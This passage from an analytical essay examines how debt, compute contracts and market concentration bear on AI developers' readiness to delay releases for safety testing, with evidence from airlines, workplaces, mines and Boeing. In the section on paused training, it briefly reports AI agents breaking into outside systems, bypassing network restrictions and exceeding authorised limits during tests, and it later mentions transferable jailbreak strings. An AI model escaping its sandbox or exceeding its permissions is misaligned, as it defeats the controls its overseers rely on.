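Shareholders can still sell their shares. Suppose Anthropic postpones a model and loses $2 billion of revenue. If investors see this as a one-off, the shares should fall by about 0.2 percent. If they conclude that Anthropic is losing its lead and the shares fall by 5 percent, the owners, including the founders and many employees, would lose more than $50 billion, and Anthropic would raise less from its next sale of shares. Investors could also reward caution if they feared an accident more than a delay.

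A public company has to explain its decisions to these investors. thezvi thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the prospectus, so that it sounds like a normal company. He also reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic won't slow down alone. The wording is weak evidence of how the company will behave, because companies write prospectuses partly to sell shares and partly to protect themselves against lawsuits.

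### What a two-month delay costs

Anthropic expects to owe SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity has arrived in December 2026, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Suppose a developer with that contract, and no other chips, has a new model ready but wants two more months of testing. It would owe about $6.2 billion for those months whether it released the model or not, so the delay wouldn't add to the bill. Nor could it avoid the payments by cancelling the contract, because even if it could already give 90 days' notice, the notice period would outlast the delay.

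In the meantime, the developer can use the chips to serve its older models, so they don't sit idle. This is realistic for Anthropic, whose customers have consistently wanted more compute than it has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In the table, the $6.2 billion comes from the SpaceXAI contract and the other figures are invented.

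| Over two months | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $9.0 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Payment to the supplier | $6.2 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Other costs | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Change in cash | +$0.8 billion | −$1.2 billion |

The delay costs the developer $2 billion in revenue because it sells the older model instead of the new one. The price of the chips doesn't affect this figure. If customers who would have brought in $200 million a month left for a rival for a year, the cost would rise to $4.4 billion. A developer with no older model to sell would lose the full $9 billion.

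A long contract can still make delay more expensive by giving the developer more chips. With twice the capacity, it could sell twice as much of the new model, so it would lose $4 billion by waiting. But its income would also double, so it could bear the loss as easily as before.

The payment itself matters only when the developer can't cover it. If the developer started with $10 billion in the bank, it would have $8.8 billion left after the two-month delay. If it started with $1 billion, it would be $200 million short and would default unless someone lent it the difference. Borrowing $200 million for two months at 13 percent interest costs about $4 million, which is tiny compared with the $2 billion. So the commitment changes the decision only if the developer is short of cash and lenders turn it down, perhaps because they take the delay as a sign that the model has failed.

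### How close Anthropic is to running short

Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Including credit lines, it could draw on $146.6 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). The cash alone is almost twice the commitments due in the following year, or about three times with the proceeds of the offering. A loss of $2 billion would be 1.5 percent of the September cash. For now, Anthropic can't plausibly claim that its contracts leave it no time for testing.

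That could change towards 2030. After September 2027, the commitments average about $117 billion a year until the end of the decade, while revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at $68 billion a year. If revenue stayed there, other costs stayed near the $20 billion a year that the second-quarter accounts suggest, and Anthropic raised no money after the public offering, it would run out of cash around the middle of 2030. If revenue immediately fell by half, it would run out in spring 2029. Both dates are rough, and cancelling the SpaceXAI contract or increasing revenue would postpone them. Revenue rose by 47 percent in the third quarter alone.

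Credit may become more expensive for Anthropic just when it needs it. The company can pay part of its lease costs by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. The notes carry 9 percent interest, which rises to 13 percent if Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions. If all the notes were issued, the increase would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest. This gives managers a reason to avoid a delay that would push revenue below the agreed level, although the amount is small compared with Anthropic's cash today. Amazon has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, which a postponed release wouldn't directly affect.

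Lenders consider Anthropic somewhat risky. According to thezvi, its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt yields about 8.5 percent.

### Why owners gamble near default

A firm close to default may release too early even when waiting would be better overall for those with a financial stake in it. Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained why in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Shareholders keep whatever is left after the firm pays its debts, but limited liability means they don't have to make up a shortfall. A gamble can therefore benefit them at the lenders' expense.

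Suppose a developer owes $10 billion at the end of the year. If it finishes testing its new model, it will have $9 billion by then. If it releases the model now, it has a 60 percent chance of ending up with $12 billion and a 40 percent chance of a serious failure that leaves it with $2 billion. Releasing now would leave it with $8 billion on average, $1 billion less than waiting. But if the firm waits, its lenders take all $9 billion and its owners get nothing, while an early release gives the owners a 60 percent chance of $2 billion.

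| | Wait | Release early, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | $0 | $1.2 billion |
| Lenders | $9.0 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Owners, if the firm had another $10 billion | $9.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Lenders, if the firm had another $10 billion | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion |

With another $10 billion, the firm can pay its lenders whatever happens. The owners then bear the whole loss from a failure, so they prefer to wait.

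Lenders know this and can protect themselves by charging higher interest, limiting what the firm does with their money, or asking for a guarantee. Broadcom has guaranteed part of a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance chips for Anthropic, and it could lose up to about $43 billion if Anthropic stops paying. The guarantee gives Broadcom more reason to watch how Anthropic behaves, and gives the banks less. But lenders only care about being repaid, so a release that endangered outsiders without threatening Anthropic's payments would not worry them.

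Anthropic's owners are far from this situation, because a gamble that went wrong would cost them shares worth over $1 trillion. The trustees who elect most of its directors wouldn't gain from it. However, the company's value rests mostly on the future profits investors expect. If those expectations collapsed, much of that value could disappear within weeks, and the company would still be bound by its contracts.

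### Harm that a firm could not pay for

A firm with no debts can also be too careless if it couldn't pay for the damage it might do. Steven Shavell called this *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A court can't make a firm pay more than it has, so a firm worth less than $50 billion treats a $50 billion accident as if it cost only what the firm is worth.

In the earlier example, waiting two months costs the developer $2 billion. Suppose the extra testing would cut the chance of a $50 billion accident from 10 to 2 percent. It would prevent $4 billion of expected damage, so the delay is worthwhile for society. A developer worth $100 billion that has to pay for the damage it causes would wait. A developer worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, so the testing saves it only about $0.8 billion and it releases the model without waiting. In this example, any developer worth less than about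 $25 billion would do the same.

The dividing line also depends on the law. If courts hold a developer liable only when it skipped reasonable testing, a developer that waits avoids liability altogether. Waiting then saves it 10 percent of its value instead of 8, and the line drops to $20 billion. Shavell likewise finds that the problem is less severe when liability depends on carelessness.

Investment can therefore make a developer more careful by giving it more to lose. But a developer can't lose more than it is worth. If an accident did $10 trillion of damage, a developer worth $1 trillion could pay for only a tenth of it. Courts would also have to trace the damage to the developer, which is difficult if criminals used its model along with other tools. And nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. Similarly, thezvi notes that Anthropic's stock and bonds would perform identically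 in that case, so share prices can't be expected to discourage the worst risks.

### Shortened tests and paused training

The clearest public accusation that a developer rushed its testing came in April 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from several months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. People familiar with the tests blamed competition for the shorter testing times. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

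Both explanations could be partly true, since an automated test may do in a day what once took a team weeks. But automation doesn't help with dangers no one has thought to test for, and finding those takes time. The report provides little evidence about fixed commitments. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round, the largest by a private technology company up to then, so a cash shortage probably wasn't why it was hurrying, and rivalry is the more likely motive.

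In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. OpenAI acted after agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

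On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all work in which they use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

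The shelved release is the best evidence here that a developer with large bills can still hold back a model. OpenAI gave up the extra revenue that the new model would have earned over the old one, but it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which is the less costly situation in the delay example. It also had commercial reasons for caution, since another break-in could have driven away customers and provoked regulators. The decision therefore doesn't show that OpenAI put safety ahead of money, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have stopped sooner with fewer bills to pay.

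Anthropic's pauses were narrower. It suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after its models entered real computer systems without permission during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Separately, it delayed the start of training for a new model by more than a month to better protect the model against theft, The Indian Express reports. With over $130 billion in cash and investments, Anthropic could easily afford the delay. The protection also served its commercial interests, because a rival with a stolen copy could sell the same service without paying for the training.

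Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day before it set the price range for its shares. A new product was useful to a company about to meet investors, but the date alone doesn't show that anyone cut the testing short. Anthropic also limited Mythos to organisations it had vetted, and so gave up some sales.

Some of the pauses have ended. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Anthropic's delay to its new model was temporary, and its suspension of risky training lasted several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI has lifted the September pause. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. thezvi, writing about the prospectus a month later, expected a 6.2 version of Astra, but that forecast doesn't confirm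 that training has resumed.

Both companies could raise billions when they paused, so their conduct can't show what a developer would do if it got a worrying test result while its lenders were refusing new loans. Airlines and factories have run short of cash often enough for researchers to measure what happened to safety.

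## What other industries show about financial pressure and safety

AI developers have had too few serious accidents for anyone to measure how a shortage of money affects their safety. Older industries have longer records, which researchers have used to compare safety at firms that were short of money and firms that weren't.

### How an organisation drifts towards danger

Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explains in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) how an organisation can become dangerous without anyone deciding to take a risk. He pictures the organisation moving within a space that has three edges. Past one it goes bankrupt, past another its staff have more work than they can bear, and past the third it has accidents. Managers steer away from bankruptcy by demanding savings, and staff steer away from overwork by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures tend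 to push the organisation towards the edge where accidents happen.

Each step can look reasonable, because a well-designed system has several defences and skipping one usually has no visible effect. Suppose a plant has ten dangerous faults a year and four independent checks, each of which misses one fault in ten. One fault in 10,000 gets past all four, so the plant can expect an accident every 1,000 years. If two departments each drop a check without telling the other, it can expect one every ten years. Even then, the plant has a 90 percent chance of getting through the next year without an accident, and both departments will have saved money.

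One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. People in different parts of the shipping company had made decisions about passenger numbers, timetables and crew working patterns, each trying to save money in their own area and unable to see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen thinks if the crew had avoided the final mistake, some other ordinary slip would probably have caused an accident later.

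Rasmussen's theory is hard to test. He supports it with court reports on four disasters, Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, but doesn't compare the organisations involved with others that stayed safe under the same pressure. Chernobyl also had no commercial competitors, so the pressure there must have come from somewhere other than a market. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. The simulation is a useful check that his account is consistent, but it isn't evidence that real organisations behave this way.

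### Airlines with thin profits

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the accident rates of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with each airline's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin reduces the risk of mistaking a financial loss caused by an accident for a cause of that accident. She also allowed for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes that affected every airline in a given year.

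In Rose's main estimate, a margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation, or roughly a typical gap between airlines) went with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would be 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise and falls slightly short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level. But the link became stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This makes it less likely that the link merely reflects good managers, who might make an airline both profitable and safe.

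The link was strongest among small airlines. Rose found no clear effect among the largest, though she couldn't rule out that the effect was the same for all sizes. She suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may supervise them more closely. If access to money protects large airlines, it should also protect AI developers that can raise billions. But if closer supervision protects the airlines, financial pressure could still reduce safety at the largest AI developers unless they are supervised closely too.

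Later results are mixed. In *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents*, Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez (2024) used quarterly data on 94 American airlines from 1991 to 2018. With the same basic type of model as Rose, they found that more profitable airlines had more accidents. Their coefficient was 0.97 and hers was −0.97, though they defined the margin differently than she did.

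They then tried a model that allows for the many quarters without any accident. In that model, profitable airlines were more likely to avoid accidents, but had more of them in the remaining quarters. Accidents at profitable airlines also killed fewer people, but this result rests on only 11 airlines. In one quarter, an airline's income was 51 times its operating costs, an extreme value that could distort the estimates. Of the ten earlier studies for which Pérez-Granja and colleagues list a yes or no answer, six found a link between profitability and safety and four found none.

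Debt seems to harm safety mainly when an airline is already in trouble. In theory, debt can improve safety by funding useful investment, or harm it by encouraging owners to take risks, since lenders bear part of any loss. *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* (Dionne, Gagné and colleagues, 1997) examined Canadian airlines from 1976 to 1987. The study found that the benefit was larger at financially healthy airlines and the harm was larger at struggling ones. According to *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016), debt was linked to accidents only at airlines with negative equity, which owed more than the book value of their assets. Owners have the most reason to take risks with lenders' money when equity is negative.

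### Debt, cash and injuries at work

Workplace injuries are much more common than plane crashes, so Cohn and Wardlaw could use far more data. They matched injury records from 25,380 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6 percent more injuries the next year, and 6.5 percent more injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. Both figures come from comparing the same workplaces over time. They are larger than existing estimates of how much injuries fall after a government inspection that ends in a penalty.

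Higher debt was followed by more injuries, but injuries did not predict later debt, so it is less likely that the cost of injuries was driving companies into debt. Cohn and Wardlaw still don't consider this strong evidence that debt causes injuries, because something else could have changed at the same time. They therefore looked at three events that gave some companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety. The table shows what each event implies for a company whose annual cash flow changes by one standard deviation, or 14.6 percent of its assets.

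| Event | Workplaces affected | Estimated change in injuries | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those of companies with profits abroad | 8.7% fewer with more cash | Less clear when compared only within industries |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those of companies with a lot of debt due within a year | 11.9% more with less cash | They already differed from the comparison group |
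| Changes in the oil price, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil companies | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 19 companies |

None of the three cases would be convincing alone, but together they are fairly good evidence, because they affected different companies and unrelated errors would be unlikely to bias all three results in the same direction. In the tax and oil cases, the effect was also stronger at companies with more debt. The credit crisis is the closest parallel to a developer whose loans fall due just when lenders have stopped lending.

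Some evidence points the other way. Filer and Golbe (2003) found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw later found that injuries fell after private equity firms bought companies, even though such buyouts usually add debt. They suggest that injuries fell because the companies no longer had to please the stock market every quarter.

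### Pressure to hit a target

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied that quarterly pressure using data from 2002 to 2011. They compared companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. According to OHS Insider, about one worker in 24 was injured at the companies that met or just beat forecasts, compared with about one in 27 at the others. Magelssen (2017) puts the difference at roughly 12 percent.

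A simple shortage of money can't easily explain the extra injuries, because the comparison group includes companies that missed their forecasts. Caskey and Ozel link the injuries to heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which managers can postpone without stopping production. Managers have strong reasons to avoid even a narrow miss. When eBay fell one cent short of the forecast for the last quarter of 2004, its share price dropped 22 percent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). The pattern doesn't prove that forecasts cause injuries, since a company may narrowly reach its target because it was unusually busy, and busy workplaces have more accidents anyway.

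Similarly, Peter Madsen found that accidents at 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its own target, according to BYU News. The chance of an accident was 7 percent lower for each 10 percent that profits deviated from the target in either direction. Pérez-Granja and colleagues instead say Madsen found more accidents below the target and fewer above it. In their own data, however, airlines with middling profits had the highest expected number of accidents.

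If these results carry over to AI, a stock market listing could add a risk that a large cash balance doesn't remove. A developer that needs one more product launch to meet a quarterly forecast may hurry even when it could easily afford to wait.

### When business is booming

A boom gives a company more money for repairs but also more reason to put them off, because stopping production loses more profit. Suppose a mine digs 1,000 tonnes of ore a day at a cost of $80 a tonne and sells it for $100. Closing for a day of repairs costs it $20,000 in lost profit. If the price rises to $130, the same repairs cost $50,000.

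Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, used changes in world metal prices, which no single mine controls, to test whether higher prices made American metal mines safer or more dangerous. When prices rose, injuries and violations of safety rules increased substantially. When mines received more cash without a reason to produce more, injuries fell.

This fits well with what Cohn and Wardlaw found in the oil industry. Higher oil prices made oil companies' non-oil workplaces safer because those workplaces got more cash while their own products were worth no more than before. Higher metal prices, by contrast, made mines more dangerous because the mines' own product had become more valuable.

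Frontier AI developers are in much the same position as the mines. Investors give them money, and customers want more of their product than they can supply. As demand grows, they lose more revenue by delaying a new model, however much cash they have. The mining results are therefore a reason to separate the effect of capital from the effect of the demand that attracts it. A grant that pays only for safety research resembles the mines' extra cash, while a surge of orders for the newest model resembles the rise in metal prices, even if some of the revenue goes to safety staff.

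### The Boeing 737 MAX

An inquiry with access to internal documents can sometimes show how financial pressure affected a particular engineering decision, which statistics can't do. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight software called MCAS relied on one faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

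Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors in their 2019 report on the first crash, none of which concerned money or deadlines. The factors included dependence on a single sensor, wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, information missing from the manuals and a badly calibrated replacement sensor.

*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the US House transportation committee, found that competition with Airbus's A320neo had led to extensive efforts to cut costs and keep to the schedule. Some documents connect that pressure to MCAS. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In 2013, Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training, and the pilots'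 manuals later left it out.

The committee's staff also found signs that Boeing had missed or ignored warnings. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived undue pressure.

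The documents show that Boeing had a financial reason to keep pilot training short and that employees knew MCAS could affect that training. They can't show that the company would have designed safer software without the financial pressure, because engineers with plenty of time also misjudge how pilots will react. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but the agreement stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct.

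Lazonick and Sakinç (2019) argued in *The American Prospect* that Boeing could have developed a new aircraft instead of spending about $43 billion on its own shares since 2013. Peter Robison, in *Flying Blind* (2021), blames a change of culture after Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody can observe what Boeing would have done without the share purchases or the merger.

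Boeing wasn't short of money, as its share purchases and its 2018 profit of more than $10 billion show. It was in a hurry because of a rival's popular aircraft and a promise to a customer. This gives reason to doubt that a rich AI developer will be careful just because it can afford to be, though a single case can't show how often rich companies behave this way.

### What carries over to AI

On balance, the evidence suggests that firms become less safe when they are short of money, especially if they already have a lot of debt. That is a reason to expect developers with large reserves to be safer than those that depend on constant new borrowing. None of these studies shows that plentiful capital by itself makes a firm more dangerous. The studies also concern firms whose own operations can hurt people, whereas much of the debt in the AI boom belongs to cloud companies and data centre owners.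 These companies don't decide how long a developer tests a model, so their debt would affect safety less directly.

The benefit of extra money may also be smaller in AI because much of the possible harm would fall on outsiders. An employer pays for part of every injury through higher wages, lost working time and insurance. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate the cost at roughly $99,000 per injury, though they warn that the figure depends on many assumptions. A company that is short of cash may skip a safety measure that would pay for itself within a few years. More cash solves that problem, but it doesn't give an AI developer a reason to pay for protection against an attack on a hospital that isn't its customer.

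It is also unclear whether results about common accidents apply to rare disasters. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel that reviewed BP's American refineries found in 2007 that the company had taken falling injury rates as a sign that its plants were safe. An AI developer could likewise reduce the number of harmful answers its chatbot gives while becoming less able to control its most capable models.

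No one can expect similar statistics for AI catastrophes either, and even one of the worst kind would be too many. Researchers would need about 3,000 accidents to detect a 7 percent difference in accident rates between two equally large groups of firms. Rose had nearly 1,000, and her main result was still uncertain.

Financial pressure could do more harm in AI than in aviation because AI lacks a settled safety standard. Rasmussen doubts that widening the safety margin alone helps for long, because people tend to use it up, as the crane owner in the earlier example did by lifting heavier loads after buying a stronger cable. He prefers to show people where the limit of safe operation is and let them practise working near it. Aviation can do this for many known dangers, since engineers can measure when a wing stalls and pilots can rehearse the recovery in a simulator. AI developers don't know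 where the limit is for many of the dangers they face, and each new model may move it.

An airline that is short of money must still meet the FAA's maintenance rules, which limits how much it can save on maintenance. AI developers still write many of their own safety rules. Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause by revising its own policy, while an airline would need the FAA's permission to skip a required inspection.

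## How concentration affects the risk and the power to stop

When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, airlines could fly many of their passengers on other aircraft. If every airline had owned only that model, the same order would have halted air travel, and officials would have hesitated much longer before giving it. AI could end up in that position because a few developers build the most capable models, a few suppliers provide their chips and data centres, and much of the American stock market depends on both groups. This concentration helps a single failure spread and makes a stop more expensive. But a government can also monitor a few developers more easily than many.

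### Many products built on one model

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in frontier models, according to CNAS, and the price of compute keeps most newcomers out. Many companies build products on these firms' models, so those products share the models' weaknesses. An attacker who finds a phrase that makes a model ignore its instructions could use it on the same day against a legal assistant, a coding tool and a hospital's booking system built on it.

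Suppose 10,000 businesses use AI, and every model has a 1 percent chance each year of developing a serious flaw. If all the businesses use one model, all 10,000 fail together about once a century. If they split evenly among ten models with unrelated flaws, 1,000 fail about once a decade. Both cases average 100 failures a year, but with ten models, the 9,000 businesses still working can help the 1,000 recover, while with one model, no business is left to help the others.

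Real models share some flaws because developers use similar methods and data. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues devised strings of text that broke the safeguards of small open models. The strings also worked against several companies' commercial models, though much better against some than others. Ten developers therefore give less protection than the calculation suggests. Sharing a model also has an advantage, because a developer that runs it on its own computers can correct a flaw for every customer at once.

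### Suppliers that developers share

Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, although its rivals had about a third of the market by the end of 2025. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of these chips. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have about two thirds of the world's cloud market.

A war or an earthquake in Taiwan would cut off new chips but leave the existing ones running. Development would slow, but customers would keep their service. A failure at a cloud company, by contrast, can interrupt service immediately. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia interrupted Snapchat, Signal and many other services for hours. A hospital that pays two AI developers in case one fails is not protected from a cloud failure if both run on the same cloud.

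Developers can protect themselves by using several suppliers. Anthropic trains on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia and has contracts with six cloud companies. But each company that holds a copy of a model gives thieves another place to steal it, and a theft, unlike an outage, can't be reversed. If the chance of a theft were 1 percent a year at each of six companies, the chance of at least one theft would be almost 6 percent a year.

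### Money that returns to its source

Suppliers and developers also depend on each other financially. In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer, which uses the money to buy the supplier's products. For example, CNAS reports that Nvidia tied its investments in OpenAI to OpenAI's commitments to buy Nvidia chips.

Under a 2026 arrangement, Amazon will pay Anthropic up to $15 billion in stages. Anthropic can spend that money as part of the $110 billion it has promised to spend on Amazon's cloud. Amazon records Anthropic's cloud payments as revenue and spends part of them on chips and data centres, which give Anthropic the computing capacity it needs to qualify for Amazon's next payment.

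The financing is only partly circular, because $15 billion covers at most 14 percent of what Anthropic has to pay. The other $95 billion must come from its customers, lenders and other investors. Suppliers also have an ordinary reason to make such deals, since they may understand a young customer's business better than a bank does. Manufacturers in many industries lend to their buyers.

Circular financing becomes dangerous when the customer gets into trouble. If Amazon invests $1 billion in a developer that spends it all on Amazon's cloud, Amazon gains $1 billion in revenue and a stake in the developer. If the developer then fails, Amazon loses both the customer and the value of the stake. Investors who took the revenue as a sign of independent demand may doubt Amazon's other sales. CNAS warns that these deals can make demand look stronger than it is, inflate valuations, and spread trouble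 from one central company to the others.

### From share prices to households

In February 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia made up 24.7 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They had produced about 41 percent of its gains since the start of 2023, according to Jefferies estimates in Business Today's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple*. If those five shares fell by 20 percent and no others moved, the index would lose almost 5 percent. Households with pensions or savings in the index would be poorer and might spend less. Lenders would also become more cautious, because a company that has to sell shares to repay a loan raises less when its share price is low.

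The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* suggests that richer households are already spending their stock gains. Consumption grew at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while total wages, adjusted for inflation, had risen by only 0.6 percent in a year. This is an inference from two totals, which don't show who spent the money. South Korea, whose stock market depends heavily on two chipmakers, has had a sharper warning. ETV Bharat's *US AI Boom Faces Threat From Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026) reports that the country's main index fell nearly 11 percent on 28 July 2026 as investors came to doubt that the AI rally would last.

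Amodei called for a deliberate AI slowdown on Saturday, 12 September 2026. On Monday, an index of chipmakers fell by 5.9 percent and Nvidia by 3.4 percent, but the S&P 500 lost only 0.48 percent, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by between 1.4 and almost 2 percent that morning. The analyst Gil Luria told her that in a slowdown the cloud companies could stop building data centres, keep earning from the ones they had, and end up with more cash.

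Other news also hurt shares that day. The interest rate on ten-year government bonds briefly passed 5 percent for the first time since 2023, and oil prices rose. But higher interest rates don't easily explain why the software companies ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday gained between 4 and 7.4 percent. The slowdown explains these gains better, because investors had been selling software shares for fear of competition from AI companies.

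The fall still gives little indication of what a real stop would cost. No company had announced a halt to training, and Luria doubted one was coming. The chip index was also still up 57 percent for the year. In *Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026), one investment manager told Reuters that credible safety rules would make long-lived data centres easier to finance. Another expected shareholders to demand constant growth from OpenAI and Anthropic once both were public. According to Mint's *US market crash*, Altman said that same weekend that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it needed to focus on safety.

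### How much growth depends on AI

Jefferies estimates that AI investment supplied 1.39 points of the 2.1 percent growth in the US economy in the year to September 2026, or about two thirds, according to NDTV Profit. This doesn't mean the economy would have grown by only 0.7 percent without AI, because GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If an American company spends $100 million on servers from Taiwan and $40 million on American builders, its investment is $140 million, but GDP rises by only $40 million because statisticians subtract the imported servers.

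Jefferies probably doesn't subtract the imports. In an earlier note on the first three quarters of 2025, it divided a $193 billion rise in AI-related investment by a $438 billion rise in GDP to get 44 percent, according to LatestLY's *AI Investment Collapse Could Make US Economy Vulnerable* (2026). By the same method, consumer spending accounted for another 61 percent. The shares add up to 105 percent, which is possible only because the method leaves out items that reduced GDP growth. The newer estimate is larger but appears to be calculated the same way.

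Estimates that subtract imports are much lower. According to FXStreet's *US GDP*, TD Securities calculates that AI investment added 0.7 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025, while related imports subtracted 1.3. TD Securities puts AI's contribution for all of 2025 at about zero, while Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) puts it at 0.4 points.

Imported AI equipment is subtracted from GDP as an import, but it also counts as investment or inventory, which offsets the subtraction. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* mistakenly counts only the imports. It reports that they took about 1.5 points off US growth in the third quarter of 2026, and concludes that AI investment is holding the economy back. Investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent that quarter, according to Boston 25 News'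 *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) ran the Federal Reserve's economic model with and without the AI boom. He estimates that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent when combined with stock market gains. Part of the effect disappears because higher demand raises interest rates, which reduces other investment such as housing. Furman warns that this is only one model, and he leaves out any productivity gains from AI.

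| Source | Period | Subtracts imports? | AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferies, in NDTV Profit | Year to September 2026 | Probably not | 1.39 points of 2.1% growth |
| Jefferies, in LatestLY | First three quarters of 2025 | No | 44% of growth |
| Morningstar | 2025 | Not stated | 0.4 points of growth |
| TD Securities, in FXStreet | 2025 | Yes | About zero |
| Furman | Whole boom so far | Yes | GDP 0.3% higher, or 0.6% with stock gains |

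Furman's figures are the most useful for judging the effects of a stop, because a company that cancels an order for foreign servers reduces both imports and investment.

### What dependence adds to the cost of a stop

If a stop ended construction and wiped out the stock gains, Furman would expect roughly the reverse of the boom's effect, but faster. A loss of 0.6 percent of GDP is about $500 per American a year. Jones values a life at $10 million, so a year's stop would be worth $500 per person if it lowered each person's risk of death by about 1 in 20,000. People who want to slow AI down are usually worried about far larger risks. The true cost could be considerably higher, because this estimate leaves out the benefits of better models and any panic among lenders, but growth figures alone are still a weak argument against a stop.

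AI investment can also make a stop politically harder. Data & Society's *The Big AI State* (2026) quotes President Trump as writing that this investment is helping to make the US economy the "HOTTEST" in the world. After the calls for a slowdown in September, he described the dangers of AI as "a hoax", according to Reuters. He may have other reasons for that view, but a president who takes credit for a boom has a reason not to interrupt it. The companies that would lose most from a stop also have more money and more reason to lobby than the many people who would each become slightly safer.

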